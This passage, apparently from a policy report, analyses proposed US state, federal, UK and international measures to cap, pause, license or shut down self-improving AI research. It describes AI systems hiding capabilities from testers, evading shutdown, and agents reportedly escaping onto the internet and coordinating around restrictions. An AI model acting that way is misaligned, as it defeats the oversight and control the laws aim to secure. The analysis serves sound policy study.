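| Those experiments and the training run that uses their results | 56 | No |

Suppose the cap counts only work done without human input. If staff stopped approving experiments and let agents launch them, the company's total would rise from 6 units to 22 and break the cap. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep a person clicking "approve", even if that person reads nothing. An auditor who checked only that each approval existed would find that the company had complied.

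Under the broader rule, which counts every experiment agents design, the company is 2 units over the cap. One of its agents designed a 3-unit experiment on how a model can learn to catch its own mistakes. The company could reasonably call this capability research, because a model that catches its mistakes writes better code and could help build its successor. It could also call it safety research, because such a model is less likely to mislead its users. The safety label would lower the company's total to 19 units, which complies with the cap, and raise its reported safety research from 4 units to 7. The monthly report would look better on both counts, although the agents ran the same jobs.

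A meter on the data center could not show the purpose of an agent's work, so verifiers would have to read the agent's instructions and find out how the company used the result. They might also need a rule for work with two purposes, such as counting it in both categories or dividing it between them. Counting it fully under the cap would close the loophole but discourage companies from giving AI the kind of safety research in which Anthropic's agents did well.

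A company could comply without relabeling anything by increasing its total compute. Suppose it uses 22 of its 100 units for self-improvement, 2 more than a 20 percent cap allows. If it buys 10 more units to serve customers, those 22 units become exactly 20 percent of its total, and it can continue all its experiments. For the same reason, a company with a large consumer business could do more automated research than a rival with the same research staff but few customers.

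### When total compute doubles

The amount of research allowed under a fixed percentage cap also grows with the company's compute. If total compute rises from 100 units to 200, a 20 percent cap allows 40 units of self-improvement instead of 20. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for each experiment, those 40 units do as much as 80 would have done before, so the permitted research quadruples without any change in the law.

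Quarterly adjustment could prevent this, but the emergency office would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold the amount of research steady. The table shows a company whose compute doubles smoothly over a year.

| Months since the cap began | Total compute | Units allowed at 20% | Share that keeps the limit at 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 3 | 119 | 24 | 16.8% |
| 6 | 141 | 28 | 14.1% |
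| 9 | 168 | 34 | 11.9% |
| 12 | 200 | 40 | 10% |

Each cut would look like a new restriction, and companies could fight every one. If algorithms also became twice as efficient over the year, the share would have to fall to 5 percent. A cap in absolute units would not rise when a company bought more chips, but it would still have to be lowered as algorithms improved, and it would treat small and large companies alike.

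How much a cap slows progress also depends on whether research labor can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two models gave opposite results on this question. If experiments are the bottleneck, limiting them to 20 units would slow research too. If agents can make up for fewer experiments by planning them better, a company could get more from the same 20 units every month, especially if the cap excluded the compute used to run the agents.

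### The wait between models

The waiting period works differently from the cap, and it slows development by a larger proportion as development gets faster. Suppose a company takes four months to develop each model and uses it to develop the next, producing three generations a year. A two-month wait before each new model may start work would cut that by a third, to two. If automation later shortened development to one month, the wait would cut output by two thirds, from twelve generations a year to four. Even with instant development, the company could not exceed six generations a year.

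This makes the wait a better defense than the cap against a sudden acceleration. An inspector can check it without calculating a share of a total, by comparing the date a model finished training with the date it first worked on another model.

The effect would be smaller than the example suggests, because a company could keep using the previous model during the wait and would spend some of that time on testing anyway. A more serious difficulty is deciding when a model is new, since companies can retrain a model a little every day. If each update restarted the wait, a company might have to delay a security fix. A rule that applied only to large changes would encourage companies to split them into small ones.

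### McNerney's pause

McNerney's bill would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as a moratorium within a package of bills that also covers human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Another of McNerney's bills would require continuous human oversight of AI development, with checks by outside evaluators accredited under SB 813.

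A pause is in effect a cap of zero, so the definition matters even more. In the invented company, a pause on experiments with no human input would stop 6 units of work, and staff could restart nearly all of it by approving each experiment. A pause on every experiment that agents design would stop 22 units. A pause on everything that agents take part in would stop 32 and might send engineers back to writing code by hand. One advantage of a pause over a cap is that verifiers wouldn't need to add up a company's compute, because a single prohibited experiment would be a violation.

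Focal News reports no length for the pause and no condition for ending it, and both details could determine how useful it is. If the pause ended on a fixed date, companies could prepare for that date by buying chips and collecting ideas. A company that entered a one-year pause with 100 units of compute and left it with 200 could do the postponed experiments in half the time. Regulators would still benefit if the state used the year to train inspectors and test their methods.

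If the pause ended only when a condition was met, its length would depend on the danger. The state could require a company to prove that its staff understand its agents' work, or that it can reliably stop those agents. But someone would have to judge the proof, and the verification organizations that seem the obvious choice may not be able to apply for certification until May 2027. A vague condition could make a temporary pause last indefinitely, while one that was too easy to meet would end it with the first favorable audit.

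McNerney's approach would restrict the research sooner than Becker's, assuming that Becker's limits require a finding first. Becker's would let the research continue and have officials slow it when the reports gave them a reason. The better choice depends largely on how much warning the reports would provide. If progress sped up over a year or two, monthly figures could give the emergency office time to respond. If it sped up within a few months, the state might still be verifying the first worrying report while the next generation of models was in training.

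### Objections and replies

Industry opposition to SB 53 suggests what the new bills may face. According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. An Assembly analysis of a later version says lawmakers responded to the opposition by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered.

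Becker's bill would bring back outside checks and let an agency change limits every quarter, which is much more than the attorney general lost in 2025. These parts may therefore be the hardest for lawmakers to keep. They could keep the monthly reports without the caps, which would make the bill a disclosure law like those already proposed elsewhere.

Companies have raised a similar objection to audits in the federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The Washington Examiner quotes a complaint about the bill's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements." *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner commentary supporting the bill, replies that companies without outside checks are "grading their own homework" and compares independent verification to a crash test. It accepts voluntary checks for everyday risks but not for catastrophic ones. The crash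 test comparison fits checking a finished model better than checking a report on compute. Becker's evaluators would be more like accountants, and the hard part of their job would be deciding what each experiment was for.

The cost of independent evaluation is also uncertain, and Becker said it was still being worked out. An earlier proposal for a California ballot measure, for which the state Attorney General published a fiscal estimate, would have charged companies registration fees and annual assessments to fund a special commission. The commission could have delayed some expansions of AI capability and fined companies up to 20 percent of their California revenue for certain violations. A company with $1 billion in California revenue could have owed $200 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. A limit on self-improvement would need penalties closer to those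 in the ballot proposal, since a company might gladly pay $1 million to finish a new model before its competitors.

A state cap would slow the five fastest companies but not the sixth, or any foreign developer outside California's reach. The companies could also argue that California has no business regulating computing in other states' data centers. Bonta answers that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and says he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to act. Covering the five companies together partly answers the concern about competition, because none of them would have to slow down while its closest covered rivals sped ahead. It does less about foreign competitors, and Congress could still override the state's law.

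Supporters say that doing nothing is more dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who leads the research firm Guidelight AI Standards, told reporters that using AI to train AI accelerates both the technology and its dangers. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. These arguments support slowing the research in general, but they don't show that a share of compute is the right thing to limit. The waiting period would address Adler's concern more directly, because people would have time to examine each model before it helped build another.

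The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* predicted that Becker's bill would be the main one for slowing AI development this session. Even if it passed quickly, limits might not follow soon. If the Legislature passed the bill through the ordinary process in 2027, it would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it an urgency measure. The first monthly report might then appear in February 2028, and any cap that depended on a finding would come later.

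## Bills in Congress and the UK to ban or license self-improving AI

California's proposals would slow self-improving AI with a cap, a waiting period or, in McNerney's bill, a temporary pause. Three national proposals go further and carry criminal penalties. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to ban self-improving models until a federal agency approves. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence, and its published draft would also outlaw automated AI research. None had become law by early December 2026.

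### What a prohibition can forbid

A law can ban an activity, such as letting AI do AI research. It can ban a capability, so that nobody may build a system able to do certain things, whatever method they use. Or it can require a license, which makes the work illegal without an agency's approval.

Suppose that in January a company lets a model rewrite the code that trains its next version. The company trains a new version every week, and a person approves each run. By May the newest version matches skilled people at most office and scientific work. In August a version hides some of its abilities from the company's testers.

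| Kind of rule | What officials must show | Who decides | When it affects the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an activity | Who or what chose each change to the code | A court, afterward | January, or never if the person's approval makes the work lawful |
| Ban on a capability | What the model can do | Testers, then an agency or court | May, if someone tests the model properly |
| License | That the company had no license or broke its terms | An agency, in advance | Before January |
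| Power to order a shutdown after an incident | That a listed event has happened | A government minister or cabinet secretary | August, if someone notices |

A ban on an activity applies however weak the model is, and investigators can use the company's records to reconstruct what happened. It is harder to decide whether a person's approval should exempt the work. If it does, the company can carry on past August, but if it doesn't, the ban may cover a lot of ordinary engineering.

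Under a ban on a capability, it doesn't matter who approves a model, but enforcing the ban depends on tests, and testers need a finished model. A company might learn that it had broken the law only after training the model. It would also have little reason to test thoroughly, since a high score would be evidence against it.

With a license requirement, the company has to persuade the agency before it starts, and if it starts anyway, officials need to prove only that it had no license. Licensing also delays projects, including safe ones. If the agency took 30 days to review each version, the company could train about 12 versions a year instead of 52. The agency could instead license the whole process, perhaps on condition that a person reads every change to the code, but it would then have to trust the company between inspections.

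### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

On September 28, CNBC reported on a summary of the bill that Khanna had given it. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which draws on that report, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, as well as models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity.

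In September, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill. He had probably not done so by November 24, because his office's press releases up to that date don't mention it, though they do include a child care bill he introduced that month (Office of Congressman Ro Khanna, 2026). Neither the bill's text nor any definition it gives of recursive self-improvement appears to be public.

The bill would create a federal agency focused on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The agency would write safety rules, audit frontier models, regulate advanced chips, and set standards for test environments and kill switches. It would also license the training and deployment of models. The training license matters most for automated research, because it would cover models that a company never releases. Companies would need extensive liability insurance, but only to release a model.

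Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Unlike METR, whose evidence Anthropic could redact, they would not need the company's permission to share their findings.

Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, and so would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity.

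Whether the bill would stop the company in the example depends on the missing definition. Each version of the model writes the code that trains the next, which is recursive in the ordinary sense. But under a definition like Anthropic's, which requires full autonomy, the weekly approval would put the company outside the ban. The ban on changing objectives is also unclear. A model that rewrites its training code may change which behavior training rewards, and therefore its successor's aims, but a court would have to decide whether those were the model's "own" objectives.

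The training license would probably apply in any case, since the company trains a new version every week. The criminal penalties could also give staff a strong reason to read what they approve, which a rule that merely required approval would not. If the model's new code switched off some of the logging and an employee approved it unread, a prosecutor might say that the employee had disabled a safeguard. In Stan's account, the word "knowingly" applies to deploying an unauthorized system, not to disabling safeguards.

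### Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. Some reports treated it as introduced that day, but Sanders's office called it forthcoming in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Forkast noted that it had no bill number or committee. The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) reported on September 23 that they had introduced it. The bill faces the same January 3 deadline as the Whitesides bill.

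Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

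The word "match" sets a much lower bar than "superintelligence" suggests, and a lower one than "surpass human intelligence," the phrase in the announcement from Sanders's office. The summary also does not specify which humans a system must match, and matching the average adult at most written tasks is far easier than matching the best specialist in every field. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Under the summary's definition, a prosecutor could quote that remark as evidence that the ban covered a product already on sale.

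The permanent ban would cover some automated research systems that fall short of superintelligence in the usual sense. A system that matched people at every step of AI research would have to write code, design experiments, interpret data and plan a program of work, which probably counts as a broad range of tasks. But the ban would probably not cover an agent that codes well and chooses hypotheses badly, unless the model behind it matched people in enough other fields. A company could therefore hand much of its research to AI without breaking the permanent ban.

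The temporary pause is broader and would stop "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The summary does not define "advanced", but the pause makes no exception for research led by people. In the example, the pause would stop the company in January and the permanent ban might apply from May, whether or not anyone approved the runs.

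Once the regulator's rules were in place, however, automated research with a weaker model would become legal again unless those rules restricted it. The regulator would be a new cabinet-level department, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, calls the Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

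An individual who broke or tried to break the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. The summary mentions no lighter penalty for companies, and the government might hesitate to use this one against a company whose models hospitals and banks rely on.

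Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. His announcement cites past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards were inadequate for a model. Anthropic has since replaced its unconditional promise with a conditional one, which supports the argument that voluntary promises are not enough. But the bill goes much further than those commitments, because it would impose its pause on every company at once, even those with adequate safeguards.

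### The UK bill on superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. It is a private member's bill, meaning an individual MP proposed it, not the government. Such bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains. The nonprofit ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

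ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes an almost identical definition from the bill Sobel introduced, though Sobel may have changed other clauses.

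A ban on this kind of system alone would not stop automated research with today's models. But the draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor": resources such as compute, skills such as hacking without human direction, and "accelerants" (research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely). Automated AI research is the only accelerant the draft names, and intentionally working on an accelerant would be a crime. Of the three proposals, this one bans automated research most explicitly, and prosecutors would not have to show that superintelligence was close.

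The draft defines automated research as the objective of enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy." Its examples include choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, modifying reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. Because the offense concerns an objective, a company could commit it by building agents meant to do research alone, even if the agents failed. The company's published plans could be evidence of the objective.

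An AI system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage of direction or design."

The company in the example clearly meets one of these conditions, since the model writes the training code. Whether it meets the other is uncertain. The company could argue that a person approved the new method before the run that used it, but a prosecutor could answer that the design stage had already ended, because the model wrote the code before anyone approved it. The company could largely remove the doubt by having a person approve each planned change before the model wrote it.

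The draft does not require the approver to understand what they are approving, so a company might make otherwise criminal research lawful by adding an approval button. This looks like an oversight, because the clause on dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory." Copying that test into the research clause would cover cases where a person clicks "approve" without reading.

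Even with approval, the company could be guilty of facilitating the development of superintelligence if it set out to make the next version better at autonomously breaking into computers, whoever wrote the code. Recklessness would also be enough for guilt, and the draft presumes a substantial risk whenever a company's work has materially improved one of the listed skills.

The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could owe up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and more for each day the offense continued. For a company with a turnover of £40 billion, that means up to £4 billion, plus up to £5.5 million a day. The court would also confiscate the models, code and hardware behind a superintelligence offense, and normally order their destruction.

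The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice without waiting for a trial, based only on a reasonable belief that someone has broken or is likely to break the law and that the work materially risks contributing to superintelligence. The draft doesn't limit how long a notice can last. A separate emergency direction could stop a company that had broken no rule if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of skill. It would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. Inspectors could enter company premises and test models without letting the company watch.

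The offense applies to automated research only once the Home Secretary has issued regulations that name it as an accelerant. The draft requires those regulations but sets no deadline for them, although it gives ministers six months for other tasks. A government that disliked the ban could therefore delay issuing them.

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

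In October the UK government proposed powers of its own in a clause added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes them as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The government could use these powers to discover that a laboratory had automated its research, but they would not ban the laboratory from doing so.

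### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, which needs no definition of self-improvement, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down at any time. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order developers to take these steps in proportion to the severity of the incident, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

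The events that could lead to an order include a model hiding its capabilities or evading shutdown, a loss of control, ten deaths, and $100 million in damage, according to Politico, which saw the text. The figures for deaths and damage are far lower than those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A company that defied an order would owe up to $20 million a day, ten times the daily penalty in Moran's earlier bill on incident reports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

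In the example, the company would have to keep a working shutdown system from the start, but no order could come before August. By then the model would have produced more than 30 versions of itself. Shutting down the version that hid its abilities would not undo the changes earlier versions had made to the training code, so the order would have to cover the code and later versions too.

Someone would also have to notice the incident. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around its restrictions. In two weeks, the company in the example would train two more versions.

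Lieu's bill may not cover research models. His office describes it as a response to cases in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, and in the state laws that word excludes models that only a company's own staff use. But the office also says the bill addresses the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased prototype. The bill's relevance to automated research will therefore depend on how it defines "deployed".

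The bill's advantage is that people who disagree about superintelligence can support it. Its backers include Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, whose US executive director, Connor Leahy, called it a great step but said more was needed to address the risk of extinction. The office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. The poll provides little evidence of support for banning a kind of research, because a ban would require voters to give something up.

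### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to the three bans is that they are vague. Criminal law has to make clear in advance what is illegal, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. The phrases "recursively self-improve" and "a broad range of domains or tasks" are both open to challenge on that ground.

The sponsors' main answer is to let experts settle the details. Khanna's agency would write the safety rules, a board of AI experts would advise Sanders and Casar's department, and UK ministers would issue regulations. Khanna also says he drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on what AI executives wanted. Expert rules would help once written, but Khanna's ban and the Sanders and Casar pause would begin before then, when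 companies would most need to know what they may do.

The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by punishing a company for defying an order, since a company knows whether it has received one. The bans could work the same way. An agency would order a company to stop a particular line of research, and only refusal would be a crime. Enforcement would start later, because the agency would have to find the research first.

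A related objection is that a ban would catch ordinary automated tuning. Developers have long used programs that try hundreds of settings for a training run and keep the best. This produces a better model without a person choosing the final settings, so a carelessly worded ban on models that "improve themselves" might cover it. The UK draft handles this case better because the researcher specifies the method in advance, including the range of settings to try. The program would act with material autonomy only if it moved on to methods that nobody had approved.

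The UK draft poses a different problem for ordinary research because its offense, unlike the duties in the state laws, applies to work of any size. A doctoral student whose agent designs and runs small experiments unattended could fall within the wording of the offense, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The draft includes a defense for individuals who could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and it protects people who report accidental breaches, but neither would help the student, who knows what the agent is for. A compute threshold would solve this, although it would also let a company do automated research on models just below the threshold.

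Khanna's bill would avoid that problem by concentrating on four companies, but Meta is not one of them. Sanders's office says AI from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

Other critics object to new agencies. Forkast reports that in early September all G20 members endorsed principles that recommend using existing regulators rather than creating new ones just for AI. Casar responds that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." That is a reason for more regulation, but not for a new department. A better reason for a new department is that no existing regulator has staff who can judge whether a training run is safe, although Congress could give that job to CAISI. In the UK, Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for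 a single AI regulator. That regulator would be better suited to make licensing decisions than the Home Office.

In a commentary supporting the Kill Switch Act, Lieu answers the complaint that controls hold the industry back by arguing that brakes allow cars to go fast. He also compares a shutdown order with a recall of dangerous cars or contaminated food. These comparisons suit a product that fails after release, and companies probably would sell more to cautious customers if their systems had reliable controls. But the comparisons do not suit a ban, which is meant to stop development.

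The last common objection is that research would move abroad. The UK draft does not punish work done wholly outside the country, but the offense applies when a substantial part of the technical or organizational work takes place in the UK. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have to move its researchers and managers as well as its computers to avoid the offense. It could do that, since its parent company is American.

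Sobel replies in a PoliticsHome article that nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. On that view, the UK gains by not hosting one, even if someone else builds it. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, though Sobel accepts that it may not secure one by itself. His argument is strong if the research ends in a system that nobody can control. It is weaker for the automated research that companies do today, because a country that banned it would lose jobs and expertise now to guard against a danger that might come later and from somewhere else.

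The United States has more influence over where the research is done because most of the leading developers are American. Both American proposals would combine domestic rules with export controls and international agreements, and Khanna's would also regulate chips. A company that moved its research abroad would then need to find computing power and a government willing to host it.

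## Proposals for an international slowdown

An international agreement would close the main loophole in a national ban by applying the same limits to companies that move their research abroad. Scientists, AI companies and their employees have made most proposals for such an agreement. Governments have so far agreed to little more than talks.

### The Beijing red line

The idea of an international limit on self-improving AI is older than any of the bills. In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The statement's first red line rules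 out any AI that can "copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. It also covers an AI that creates new systems at least as capable as itself, so a company could not avoid the limit by calling the successor a different model.

The Beijing line is stricter than the UK draft bill in one respect, because it requires a person to help as well as approve. Under the UK draft, the company in the earlier example, whose model rewrites its own training code every week, might make its research lawful by approving each change in advance. But the Beijing statement doesn't specify how much help is enough, and a company could argue that writing the first instruction counted. The line also concerns what a system is able to do, so a model that could improve itself would cross it even if its developer never let it try. To find out whether a model had crossed the line, the developer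 would have to test for a dangerous ability.

The signatories could not enforce any of this. On the second day they met senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A follow-up, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposed that developers prove to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. An international body would set standards for these proofs, and countries could deny market access to companies that did not meet them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), credits such meetings with informing later official negotiations.

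### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

In June 2026, Anthropic ended *When AI builds itself* by arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that society and safety research could catch up. It did not call for a pause at that time. It said a meaningful one would have three requirements:

- several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions
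- each of them can verify that the others have stopped
- the agreement states what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes

Anthropic "expect[s]", but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers stopped in a way it could verify. It also considered stopping alone, which it could do immediately, but concluded that this would change which developer was ahead without starting the wider deliberation it wants.

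Some readers saw Anthropic's proposal as a business strategy. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a share sale days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train." The timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A better reason for caution is that the company gives up nothing by making the offer until somebody builds a way to verify a pause.

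### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of several companies took up the idea on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, says leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says society may need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The statement therefore asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

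The request does not include an immediate slowdown by any company, or a treaty, threshold, agency or deadline. It concerns automated development rather than all frontier AI. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this wording let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous the technology is or whether it is time to act.

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz reproduces a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (almost 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). Senior people signed at higher rates, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz found only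 SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the workers turned to the government partly because no single company can credibly slow down alone. A neutral party would have to check that everyone had slowed. Competition law is another reason. Geoff Penington of OpenAI warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues, since rivals who agree to limit what they produce can break the law. A government could authorize or require the agreement.

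The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement could begin with only the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, called the statement progress but objected to "pace" as a weasel word. He wanted it to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. The list is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but only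 weakly suggests support for any particular limit.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The name is misleading because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI. The Chinese government's version, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to "AI." The two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, not to limit superintelligence in the sense used in the Sanders and Casar bill.

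Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the U.S.-China channel. A break-in by an escaped model would be an obvious candidate, but a laboratory quietly letting AI take over its research would not, because nothing would yet have gone wrong.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).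 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding does not limit the use of AI to design new models, but it shows that the two governments can publicly agree on the principle of human control, which the Beijing scientists wanted to apply to research.

### The Manchester Compact

The British government has come closest to taking up the research question itself. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will chair the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

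- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these guardrails would limit automated research. A company whose AI led every step could comply if people could still detect a problem and intervene. The first guardrail may be the hardest to meet. The AI Security Institute, the British body that tests advanced models, told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Taken literally, the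 guardrail requires something that developers can't yet demonstrate for the models they expect to build next.

The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that every member, including China and Russia, backed an American accord on light-touch regulation in September. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but reaching agreement there may take time. Slow or stalled talks could also delay regulation in Britain, where the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

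### Why automated research is harder to detect than a training run

Any agreement to limit research would require each country to check what happens in the other's laboratories. Anthropic treats verifying compliance as a higher standard than detecting a violation, and thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other weapons or technologies. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the chips used for training also have many innocent uses.

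Training runs are the easier case for inspectors. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, takes 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 1.16 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a company needs about 13,000 chips working together the whole time. The chips would usually be in one place and draw power in coordinated surges, and an inspector with access to the site could look for both.

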